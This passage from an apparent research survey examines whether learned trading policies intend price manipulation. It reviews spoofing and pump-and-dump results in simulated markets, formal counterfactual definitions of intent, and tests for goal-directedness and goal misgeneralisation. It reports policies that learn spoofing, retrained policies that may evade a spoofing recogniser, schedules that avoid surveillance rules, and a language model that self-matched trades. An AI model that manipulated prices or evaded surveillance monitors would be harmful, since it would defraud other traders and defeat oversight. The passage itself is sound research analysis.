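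The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. After ten simulated days of training, a restricted version that could not place passive bids or cancel orders made about $405 a day. The unrestricted version made between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on the size Byrd set for the passive bid. Most of that profit came from the ten traders who relied on the order book.

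To decide whether the policy was spoofing, Byrd used a recogniser, a neural network trained to detect the activity of a hand-written spoofing program. Each of its 2.6 million examples was a run of 20 actions, and about 3% came from the spoofing program. The final recogniser's only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. On unseen examples, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case. Its average score was 0.000 for a fixed honest policy, 0.842 for a fixed spoofing policy and 0.755 for the unrestricted learned policy.

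Byrd explicitly equates spoofing with a high score, but the score measures resemblance to one program, and the recogniser's accuracy in this simulation is weak evidence of how it would score an honest market maker with different habits. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Byrd retrained the policy with the recogniser penalising suspicious sequences, which cut the average score to 0.072 or less. The retrained policies still made about 40 times as much as the honest one, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to them. The retrained policies may have found an honest strategy, or a way of moving prices that the recogniser did not detect. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour the recogniser detects.

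The policy appears to have been a table of estimated rewards. With seven yes-or-no conditions and six actions, such a table has at most 768 entries, and none of them separately records how far a bid moves the price. A policy can therefore reproduce a spoofer's order pattern without the internal estimate of price impact that explanation A requires.

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, November 2023) takes a more theoretical approach. Its market maker observes its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade one unit at the market price or do nothing. The reward is the change in wealth minus αq², where q is the inventory and α measures the aversion to holding it. In the paper, any large order counts as spoofing if a limit order on the opposite side follows one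 step later.

Spoofing is profitable in this model because it changes the chance that an order trades. In Nasdaq data for Cisco, an offer at the best price had a 6.7% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy and a 17.7% chance when it was buy-heavy. A market maker with too much stock can therefore display a large bid, wait for the book to become buy-heavy and then offer the stock. The risk is that the large bid trades first and adds to the inventory. The chance of this was 18.5% in the sell-heavy Cisco book.

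Cartea and colleagues proved that the best strategy includes spoofing for some values of α if offers trade more readily than bids in a buy-heavy book and bids trade more readily than offers in a sell-heavy one. The proof also requires each side's chance of trading to rise or fall in the expected order across the three states. All six Nasdaq stocks in their results met these conditions. Spoofing becomes more frequent as the market maker tolerates more inventory risk, and stops if α is high enough or the spread shrinks to zero.

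The result describes the best possible strategy and assumes that the algorithm finds it. It also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, the conclusion still holds if the tilt fails between 20% and 50% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel it holds only up to a failure rate of about 4% to 20%.

In the model, a pattern can also occur without the intent that usually goes with it. In an Amazon example, spoofing was the best strategy only when the market maker preferred the large order to trade, because the market maker could then resell quickly into the tilted book. In the equivalent Cisco example, the preference depended on α. A person who wanted the large order to trade would lack the intent to cancel that US law requires, even though the sequence meets the paper's definition of spoofing. The 18.5% fill rate is also far above the 0.08% for Coscia's large orders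 in Chicago.

### Twenty small purchases and one sale

Both Byrd and Cartea and colleagues gave their traders an order suitable for use as a decoy. In the July 2026 paper *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the policy chooses only how much to buy or sell in each of 21 periods, up to 15 units. Every order trades, so there is nothing to cancel, and the manipulation resembles a pump-and-dump: buying to raise the price and then selling. The price follows

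Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ · sign(vₜ) · |vₜ|^δ + noise, and the trade takes place at Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ

where v is the quantity bought (negative for sales), θ = 0.0001 sets the lasting effect on the price, and κ = 0.0003 sets the temporary cost of trading quickly. The exponent δ is 0.1, which makes the lasting effect almost independent of size: a trade 20 times larger moves the price only 35% further. Many small purchases therefore raise the price much more than a single large sale lowers it.

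Suppose a trader buys α units in each of the first 20 periods and sells all 20α in the last. Each purchase raises the price for the later ones, but the final sale takes place after all 20 increases. The expected profit is

210 · θ · α^1.1 − 420 · κ · α² = 0.021 · α^1.1 − 0.126 · α²

This is positive for any α below about 0.14 and peaks at about 0.0005 when α is near 0.07. At one unit per period, the trader loses 0.105.

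The policy observed the time, its inventory and the current price. Its training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses one neural network to choose trades and another to estimate their future reward. After 500 training episodes, the policy bought for 20 periods and sold in the last. At the two lower levels of price volatility, its profit averaged 0.0005 per run over 1,000 new test runs, about the most that the steady schedule above can earn.

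However, much of this strategy came from the set-up. The reward at each step was Sv − κv², whose first term rewards buying at any positive price, regardless of what the price does afterwards, even though buying spends cash. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the policy sold first. A rule requiring the policy to finish with no inventory then forced the opposite trade in the last period. Training did shift the policy towards the smaller trades needed for a profit. But a network that ignored the price and bought a small fixed amount each period could have earned the same average profit, so the result is weak evidence that the policy represented its own price impact.

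The researchers compared DDPG with a conventional method that was given the correct price equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated trades.

| Volatility per period | DDPG, 500 episodes | Conventional method, 500 sets of trades | Conventional method, 5,000 sets of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 (not significant) | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
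| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At the middle level of volatility, the conventional method estimated δ at 0.79 on average with the smaller sample, so it chose trades suited to a different market. Even with 5,000 sets of trades, only 5% of its repetitions gave a result distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance alone would produce. DDPG avoided this problem by learning directly from outcomes. At the lowest volatility, the larger sample made the estimates accurate enough for the conventional method to do better.

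The highest of the three volatilities is the realistic one, because the researchers derived it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two are each less than a fifth as high. Volatility does not change the expected profit of a fixed schedule, but it makes that profit harder to detect. At the highest volatility, DDPG's results varied so much between runs that distinguishing an average gain of 0.0005 from zero would take roughly 30,000 runs. Even a strategy optimised with the true parameters made no significant profit in 1,000 tests.

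By this evidence, policies easily learned to manipulate prices when price impact was highly concave and the market was calm. The study does not show that a policy could learn the same strategy from noisy real prices.

### When a displayed order covers its costs

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) returned to orders that are displayed and then cancelled. Its simulator uses the same imbalance measure as before, here called I, but counts all waiting orders instead of only those at the best prices. Nandi, Bose and colleagues tested several assumptions about how prices respond to I. In the linear version, other traders' quotes move one tick in the direction of I with probability |I|.

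The simulated book normally holds 30 lots on each side. Adding 40 lots to one side makes the imbalance 40/100, which gives a 40% chance of a one-tick move. A schedule that trades two lots on the other side in each of 12 cycles therefore gains about 12 × 2 × 0.4 = 9.6 tick-lots (one tick of price on one lot) per session. The best schedule from the initial automated search gained 9.78.

This gain is the difference between the schedule's wealth with and without the price response, and it can be positive even when the schedule loses money. The schedules used market orders for their real trades, paying half the spread, or one tick, on each lot. Trading 24 lots therefore cost 24 tick-lots plus 1.2 in fees, more than the displayed orders could recover. In most of the tests with the linear response and the responses fitted to real data, the schedules lost 15.7 to 24.5 tick-lots a session.

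The result reverses if quotes are assumed to jump two ticks whenever imbalance exceeds 0.4. A script that displays 60 lots then makes an average profit of 22 tick-lots. The script profits only if the display moves the price by more than the cost of crossing the spread, so a wide spread discourages spoofing here. A wide spread encourages spoofing in the model by Cartea and colleagues, where both sides of the manoeuvre are limit orders, which earn the spread when they trade.

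To find a realistic price response, Nandi and colleagues examined five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. A one-unit change in imbalance predicted a price move over the next second of 0.35 half-spreads for Intel and 0.48 for Microsoft, but at most about 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google. Larger searches using the Intel and Microsoft figures found gains of 3.32 and 5.03 tick-lots, respectively. Measuring the moves in ticks instead of half-spreads largely removes the difference between the stocks. These estimates are predictive and don't measure what one trader's display would cause.

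A separate test directly measured how displayed orders affect prices in ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which prices move only through other traders' reactions. Orders displayed one tick behind the best price moved the midpoint by about 0.09 half-spreads after one second and 0.5 after five. Displaying six times the normal depth did not increase the effect. Part of the effect may have come from displayed orders that traded, rather than from other traders reading the order book. The test detected no profit from displaying orders, although it could have missed one smaller than about two cents a share.

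Byrd had found large profits in the same simulator, but that market included ten traders who acted on order book imbalance. The ABIDES market in *TradeGauntlet* contained noise, value and momentum traders and adaptive market makers. Spoofing thus depends on the other traders as well as the reward. If those traders ignore displayed orders, a policy trained among them would have little to learn from displaying orders.

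The reward in these searches favoured schedules that gained from the price response and penalised those that triggered surveillance alerts. The searches found schedules that avoided the simulator's rules, although a detector trained on similar schedules caught all of them. Because the researchers had specified the aim of gaining from moved prices, the results do not show that a profit reward would produce it. A policy rewarded for total profit, and free to stay out of the market, would have done better by not trading than by following the money-losing schedules.

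The study also ran 1,680 sessions in which two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did ordinary trading tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or quoting on both sides of the market. Every alert came from a self-match, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own waiting orders. With no controls and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Turning on the price response had no detectable effect on either model's alerts or trading volume as a market maker. Neither model was trained on profit during the study, so the absence of spoofing alerts does not show what such training would produce.

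### What each study counted as manipulation

| Study | What the researchers rewarded or optimised | Grounds for calling the result manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Profit, including a benchmark payoff | Trading losses that raise the benchmark payoff |
| Byrd | Realised profit less message charges | A high score from a trained recogniser |
| Cartea and colleagues | Wealth less an inventory penalty | A large order followed by one on the other side |
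| *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* | A price-times-quantity reward less trading costs | Expected profit from starting and ending with no inventory |
| Nandi and colleagues | Gain from the price response less an alert penalty | Alerts for set order patterns, with the gain measured separately |

The July paper uses a definition from financial theory, under which a strategy is price manipulation if it starts and ends with no holding and makes an expected profit purely through its own effect on the price. This precisely identifies a weakness in the market model, but it does not refer to what the trader represents or wants, so a strategy can meet the definition whether the trader planned it or found it by trial and error.

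Measuring the effect on price has a different weakness, because honest traders can also benefit from moving the price. Nandi and colleagues scripted one trader to make markets, leaving its quotes in place for five minutes. Under the Microsoft response, it gained 10.7 tick-lots from the price response, more than any schedule the searches found. A large benefit from moving the price therefore cannot rule out explanation B.

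None of these criteria distinguishes A from C, and none of the studies examined the inside of a network to tell them apart. The July paper had a suitable network, with three layers of 64 units, but reported only its trades and profits. Nandi and colleagues switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning and recorded the models' orders. The policy-gradient search in the same study adjusted probabilities for six schedule settings, so it had no network that could hold an estimate of the price.

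Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, came closer to asking whether a policy takes account of its own impact. They compared deep reinforcement learning traders with an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked. The learned policies adjusted for price impact in broadly the right way, but not always by the right amount. This comparison is evidence of how the policies behaved, but it doesn't show what they represented.

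None of these studies tested a learned policy in a live market. Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq records from April 2023 to estimate how often hypothetical orders would have traded. Nandi and colleagues replayed their schedules against real price paths, and the average gain under the Microsoft response was 2.67 tick-lots, close to the 2.84 on simulated paths. But the historical prices could not react to the new orders, so the price reaction that produced the gain still came from the simulator.

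## Definitions of intention that can be tested, and what behaviour alone cannot settle

To tell explanation A from explanation C, an investigator needs a definition of intention precise enough to apply to software, which the simulated-market studies did not supply. The main proposals rest on a counterfactual test, in which the investigator supposes that the suspected aim was guaranteed in advance and considers whether the agent (anything that chooses between actions) would still have had a reason to act as it did.

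### What the law asks of a definition

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) derives requirements from criminal law, mainly English. Some concern the algorithm, which must be able to choose between actions, prefer some states of the world to others, and predict the results of its actions with its own causal model. Ashton calls this a subjective causal model because it may be wrong.

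The definition must also judge intention by what the agent foresaw when it acted. An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or that never happens, so an assassin who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to kill. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps it must bring about to reach it. A policy could therefore intend to lower the price with a display that rarely works, even if it wants the lower price only as a means to buying cheaply.

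Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. Ashton lets an observer infer the aim if the agent had another action that was less likely to cause the result. The justification is that courts do much the same when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts.

That inference counts some side effects as aims. The honest seller in the model by Barzykin and colleagues could have offered less, so the seller would directly intend the unwanted fall in price. In Ashton's main example of a side effect, someone bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber could have stayed at home, which was less likely to kill the passengers, so their deaths would also count as an aim.

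### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a stricter test. They model an agent with beliefs about what causes what and a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of affairs. They fix an outcome at the value the agent's action would give it. If some other action then does at least as well as the chosen one, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome.

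A test of intention that fixes one outcome at a time can miss intended outcomes. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people and values each death at 50. If one of them were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore fix a set of outcomes together and require that fixing any smaller set would not change the agent's choice.

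Their test identifies variables, such as the price, that the agent wants to affect. To identify the intended outcome, they add that the agent intends whichever possible value of the variable it would like best. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found two faults in this step, using the example of a recommendation algorithm whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. In an equivalent trading example, the price sometimes drops five ticks on unrelated news, and sometimes drops two ticks when traders react to an order the policy displays. Because the five-tick drop is the best possible outcome, the policy would count as intending it despite having no influence over it, and would not count as intending the two-tick drop, which was its reason for displaying the order.

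Ward and colleagues repair this by defining intention over outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W]

U is the agent's total utility, and E is the expectation under the agent's own model. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the suspected one, and W contains the settings in which the test guarantees those outcomes. The right-hand side is the alternative policy's expected utility if the outcomes in Y were the same as under π. A minimality condition requires that no smaller Y or W satisfy the inequality, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

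Under this definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision actually causes that outcome, so a fall that the news would have produced anyway no longer counts as intentionally caused.

### The 200-contract order

Suppose the policy has to buy 10 contracts and can either display the 200-contract sell order first or simply buy. Utility is the number of ticks gained relative to simply buying.

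Under explanation A, the expected two-tick fall saves 20 ticks on the purchase. There is a 1.5% chance that someone buys all 200 contracts and the policy loses one tick on each, an average loss of 3 ticks. Displaying the order therefore earns 17 ticks, and simply buying earns 0. If the test guarantees the fall, a policy that displays nothing saves 20 ticks without risk, which is more than 17, so the inequality holds. If the test guarantees nothing, that policy earns 0 and the inequality fails. The fall alone is therefore a minimal set, so the policy intends it.

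It does not intend the unwanted fills. Fixing them alone would leave the alternative with −3. Fixing both them and the fall would give the alternative 17, which satisfies the inequality, but fixing the fall alone would also satisfy it.

Under explanation B, the 17 ticks come from fills of the large order. If those fills were guaranteed, the alternative would earn 17, so the policy intends them. The fall brings no net gain, because the policy loses as much on contracts it already holds as it saves on new ones. If the fall were guaranteed, the alternative would still earn 0, so the policy does not intend the fall.

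A policy that benefits from both the fills and the fall is harder to classify. If it gains 17 from fills and 20 from the fall, displaying the order earns 37. The alternative earns less than this if only one of the benefits is guaranteed, and the same amount if both are.

| Source of the gain | Display the order | No order | No order, fall guaranteed | Does the policy intend the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
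| The fall (A) | 20 − 3 = 17 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Fills (B) | 17 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both | 20 + 17 = 37 | 0 | 20 | Yes, along with the fills |

The last verdict is questionable, because this policy would have displayed the order even if the fills were the only benefit. When the alternative is to do nothing, the definition treats every welcome effect as intended if it is worth more than the action costs. The scripted market maker in the study by Nandi and colleagues gained from the price response simply by quoting, and that gain could count as intended if the market maker foresaw it.

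An investigator could instead ask whether the policy would still display the order if the price could not fall. Under A it would not, because it would lose 3 ticks. The policy with two benefits would, so by this version of the test it did not intend the price to fall. But by the same version, Louis did not intend either killing. Neither version matches the legal idea of a "conscious object" when an agent has several sufficient reasons.

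### The choice of alternatives and variables

The result also depends on which alternatives the test includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

The choice of alternative matters for the US spoofing offence, which concerns an intent to cancel. If displaying the order is compared with doing nothing, the policy does not intend the cancellation, because guaranteeing the cancellation of a non-existent order earns nothing. The result changes if the alternative is to display the order and leave it in the book. If the order then has a 30% chance of trading, the expected loss is 60 ticks and the total is −40. Guaranteeing the cancellation raises the total to 17,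 so the policy intends to cancel.

An honest market maker also intends to cancel its quote in some settings, such as when the quote is out of date, but intends to trade in others.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the variables in the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the person intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death if one variable covers both.

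Fraud requires an intent to deceive. A trading policy intends other people's false belief about supply as a means if its model predicts that the displayed order will create that belief and that the belief will lower quotes. Any false belief is a by-product if the model predicts lower quotes directly from the order. This direct model may be more accurate, since much of the reaction comes from other programs. Showing that a policy intends quotes to fall would therefore not settle whether it intends to deceive.

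### Purpose and knowledge

The definition by Ward and colleagues captures direct intent, which corresponds to acting purposely under the *Model Penal Code*. Oblique intent corresponds roughly to acting knowingly. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), defines it with a probability threshold C. Once an agent intends some outcome, it obliquely intends a separate outcome if either of these probabilities, according to the agent's own model, exceeds C:

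- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the success of the agent's aim.

Neither calculation uses the agent's utility function, so an investigator would need to recover only the policy's predictions. If the threshold C were 95%, a policy of type B whose model predicted a fall with 97% probability would obliquely intend the fall. At 60% it would not, though it might still be reckless. The Code requires practical certainty but gives no percentage, so whoever applies the definition must choose C.

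The second probability covers plans that seldom work. Ashton describes a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. The bomber cannot be nearly certain that the passengers will die, but is certain that they will if the bomb explodes and the insurance pays out. Similarly, a display might move the price only one time in ten, but whenever it does, whoever sells to the policy receives less, so the policy would obliquely intend that loss. This rule follows proposals by the Law Commission of England and Wales. The Code's definition of knowledge has no equivalent rule.

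The distinction between intending an effect and foreseeing it can decide a case, because price manipulation usually requires specific intent. A policy that predicted its quotes would depress the price, but did not choose them for that purpose, would lack the equivalent of that intent.

### From beliefs to behaviour

Applying these definitions directly requires access to the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, in which Γ stands for the way a system's policy would change after any intervention on its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it belongs to a minimal set Y for which

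Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

where M is a causal model of the real environment. In words, the system changes its policy once the outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues applied this definition to a video-game agent and to the language model GPT-4.

They prove that the two definitions coincide under two assumptions. The first is that the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every intervention. The second is that it prefers π to the alternative only when π yields strictly higher expected utility.

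The running example shows why both matter. Under A, with the fall guaranteed, a policy that keeps displaying the order earns 17 ticks and one that stops earns 20. An optimal policy stops, but only because unwanted fills cost 3 ticks. If displaying the order were free, both policies would earn the same, and the result would depend on the rule about ties. A network trained on noisy profits might not respond to a 3-tick difference. It would then keep displaying the order, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had not intended the fall.

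The opposite mistake is also possible. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could ascribe intention to almost anything that adapts. For example, a policy of type C might display the order whenever the price is above its recent average. If an investigator guarantees the fall by lowering the price beforehand, this removes the trigger, so the displays stop and the policy looks like type A.

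Keeping the policy's observations unchanged would avoid that mistake, but then a policy of type A could not tell that the fall was guaranteed and would have no reason to stop. A fair test has to give the policy information a planner would understand, without changing the patterns that could trigger a reflex.

### When there is no model to consult

The subjective definition cannot be applied under Explanation C. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions earn reward without learning a model of the environment, may not explicitly predict the result of any action. If a policy has no estimate of how its display affects the price, neither side of the inequality has a value. The fall in price can still be a selected effect, a concept from the philosophical debate about biological functions.

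Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this into the theory of selected effects, which says that a trait's function is what natural selection favoured it for. Justin Garson later extended the theory to other kinds of selection, including trial-and-error learning. On that view, lowering the price can be the function of a display that training reinforced, even if neither the developers nor the policy represented that effect.

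Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. Identifying a selected effect therefore requires evidence about what happened in training, while identifying a function in Cummins's sense requires evidence about how the finished network works.

Applying the behavioural test to training can help to identify a selected effect. Suppose an investigator retrains the policy in a market where the price falls two ticks whether or not anyone displays an order. Displaying now earns 17 and holding back earns 20, so training should eliminate the displays under both A and C. Under B, where the profit comes from fills, training should preserve them. Retraining can therefore separate B from A and C, but to separate A from C, the investigator has to test the finished policy without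 training it further.

A selected effect is neither purpose nor knowledge under the Code, since both require awareness. It can also be hard to identify. A frog snaps at small dark moving objects, most of which are flies, and philosophers disagree about whether the snap is for catching flies, food or small dark objects. Similarly, a profitable display provokes other traders, lowers the price and raises profit. If these effects always occur together in the training market, we cannot tell from the training which of them the display is for.

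### Two rewards, the same trades

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that an observed behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, pointed out that the answer is never unique. For example, a reward of zero in every situation makes every policy optimal. Similarly, *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) observes that an agent that helps another could be altruistic, expect something in return or be building a coalition.

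A small trading case shows how this affects intention. The policy decides only whether to display the large order, and a fixed program then buys the 10 contracts and cancels whatever is left. The price falls two ticks after a display if the book is thin, and does not move if it is deep. One possible reward is trading profit. The other gives 20 ticks for displaying a large order in a thin book, as a scheme to encourage market making might, and subtracts the cost of fills.

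| Book | Choice | Reward for trading profit | Reward for displayed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Display | 20 − 3 = 17 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Thin | No order | 0 | 0 |
| Deep | Display | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Deep | No order | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards lead an agent to display orders in thin books and not in deep ones, so the order records are identical. An agent that understood the market and pursued trading profit would intend the fall, while one that pursued the payment for displayed orders would not. More records from the same market would never distinguish the two agents.

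The agent's competence is also unknown. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a level of rationality, and that preferring the simplest combination does not solve the problem. A policy that reliably lowers the price could be trying to lower it and succeeding, or trying to raise it so badly that the price falls. The statistical case against Smith and Nowak depended on the assumption that they were rational enough to notice a failing strategy. This is reasonable for professionals who traded for years, but an investigator would have to establish it separately for a network.

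Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a model of how agents turn rewards into actions. Classical methods assume optimal behaviour, while later ones allow for random errors. A network that has learned a fixed reflex may fit neither assumption. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate on what happens when the assumed model is wrong.

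Experiments can resolve some of the ambiguity. According to the same 2026 paper, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can watch the agent in new environments of the observer's design can, in principle, identify its goal. In the small trading case, one new environment is enough. If displays in thin books no longer lower the price, an agent pursuing profit stops displaying, because displaying would lose 3 ticks, while an agent pursuing the payment continues.

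However, the result assumes that the agent maximises utility perfectly, generalises perfectly to every new environment and acts where the observer can see everything relevant. A policy of type C would violate the second assumption. It might keep displaying orders in the altered market out of habit, and the observer would then mistake it for an agent that wanted the payment.

### How goal-directed the behaviour looks

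MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the hypothesis of a goal predicts what a system does. They take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that ascribing goals and beliefs to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a given goal, they consider agents at every level of competence, making each as random as its level of success allows. The score is the accuracy of the best-fitting agent's predictions minus that of random guessing:

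MEG = max E[log p(action) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, p(action) is the probability the fitted agent gives to the action taken, and n is the number of possible actions. This is the score for one decision, and the score for a longer task is the sum of the scores for its decisions.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change these scores, because the measure adjusts the fitted level of competence to compensate.

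In trading, the measure would show whether the goal of lowering the price predicts a policy's orders better than chance. It could not distinguish the two rewards in the small trading case, because they assign the same value to each choice in each book and so produce the same score. A policy also scores as highly for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving it, so the measure does not resolve the problem of competence that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

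An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a policy can appear to have a narrower goal than the one it was rewarded for. In a grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The best policy went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone fitted its behaviour better than the true reward did. Similarly, a trading policy that is rewarded for any profit, but always makes it by pushing the price down, could appear to have low prices as its final goal.

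Similarly, they prove that if actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if displays affected profit only through the price, a policy would appear at least as directed at the price as at profit. This matters little for legal purposes, because direct intent covers means as well as ends.

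The main difficulty is that A and C can receive the same score even though they could behave differently in a new market. On Dennett's view, that might be acceptable, since the goal predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which they score the policy. The measure also depends on which variables the investigator thinks to include, and it requires the ability to run policies in the environment. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Rajcic and Søgaard add that such methods struggle where several agents interact, as they do in any market.

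### What the records allow an investigator to predict

Even an investigator who knows a policy's goal, and knows that it plans optimally, may be unable to predict its choice once the fall is guaranteed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each action in the training environment, and calculate how much this assumption restricts the agent's choices in other environments.

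They give an example with two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two models of the disease make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe in training, but different ones about patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 80% of these patients and the second in 20%. Under the other, the rates are 40% and 80%. An agent could hold either model, so its past behaviour does not reveal which treatment it would choose for them.

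Their theorem also applies to the test for intention. Suppose the policy cares only about whether a session ends in profit, and that the records show the following:

| Choice | Price falls, profit | Price falls, no profit | Price does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| No order | 9% | 1% | 90% |

The question is whether the policy would still prefer to display the order if the fall were guaranteed. The records set a lower limit on the advantage of holding back, measured as a difference in the probability of profit:

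P(fall and profit, no order) + P(fall and no profit, display) − 1 = 0.09 + 0.05 − 1 = −0.86

The corresponding limit on the advantage of displaying is 0.85 + 0.01 − 1 = −0.14. Both limits are negative, so the policy could prefer either choice. To be sure that it would stop displaying, an investigator would need the first two terms in the formula to add up to more than 1. That cannot happen here, because the price falls only 10% of the time without a display, and displays that lower the price are usually profitable. The more a policy depends on its displays to lower the price, the fewer examples the records contain of the price falling without them, and the less an investigator can learn about what the policy would do if the fall were guaranteed.

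The calculation also needs outcomes both with and without the order displayed, and a policy that always displays it in a given situation provides only the first.

Behaviour constrains some beliefs more than others. It sets upper and lower limits on how much harm an agent expects one decision to cause compared with another. But if fairness depends on what the agent believes would have happened to the same person in a different group, Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show that the agent intends to be unfair, because any pattern of decisions is compatible with a model in which group membership makes no difference.

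The limits are wider if the policy has learned a substitute for its reward. Without an assumption about how the substitute relates to profit, the records rule out nothing. In the medical example, behaviour limits one treatment's disadvantage to 0.4 if the agent pursues the official measure of health. The limit rises to 0.64 if the agent instead pursues its own idea of health, which is present in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as healthy.

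An investigator who has information about the environment can exclude more of the models that fit the records. Knowing that no hidden factor drives both the price fall and the profit, for example, would exclude many of them. Evidence from several environments also helps, provided that the agent's model is correct in each. The most direct evidence would come from running the policy in a market where the price falls whether or not the policy displays the order.

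## Experiments that change the situation and watch the policy

An investigator with a copy of a trained policy can return it to the same moment and change one thing, which no court could do with a trader. The investigator first freezes the policy, so that it stops learning, and counts how often it displays the 200-contract order in a set of simulated market situations. The investigator then restarts the simulator from the same situations, with the same random numbers, and guarantees the suspected aim, for example by making the price fall whatever the policy does. If the policy displays the order much less often, the guarantee caused the change, though it is harder to establish why.

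### A video game with the coin moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the policy generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a policy remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one the reward specified.

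Such results need a baseline, because a character running right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that their trained policy collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They suggest the trained policy was just better at avoiding obstacles, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and found that the policy earned almost the same reward as before.

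A spoofing test needs a similar baseline. If a policy still displays the large order in 40% of situations after other traders stop reacting to it, the figure means little unless the investigator knows how often an honest market maker would display such an order in those same situations.

The policy's behaviour fitted the goal "go right", but it also fitted the goal of reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the policy reached it, the policy passed through and kept going. They had trained the policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic seemed to favour different goals, even though the same training had produced both. So if a trading policy's critic gives high estimates when the price is falling, that doesn't establish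 that the policy acts to make the price fall.

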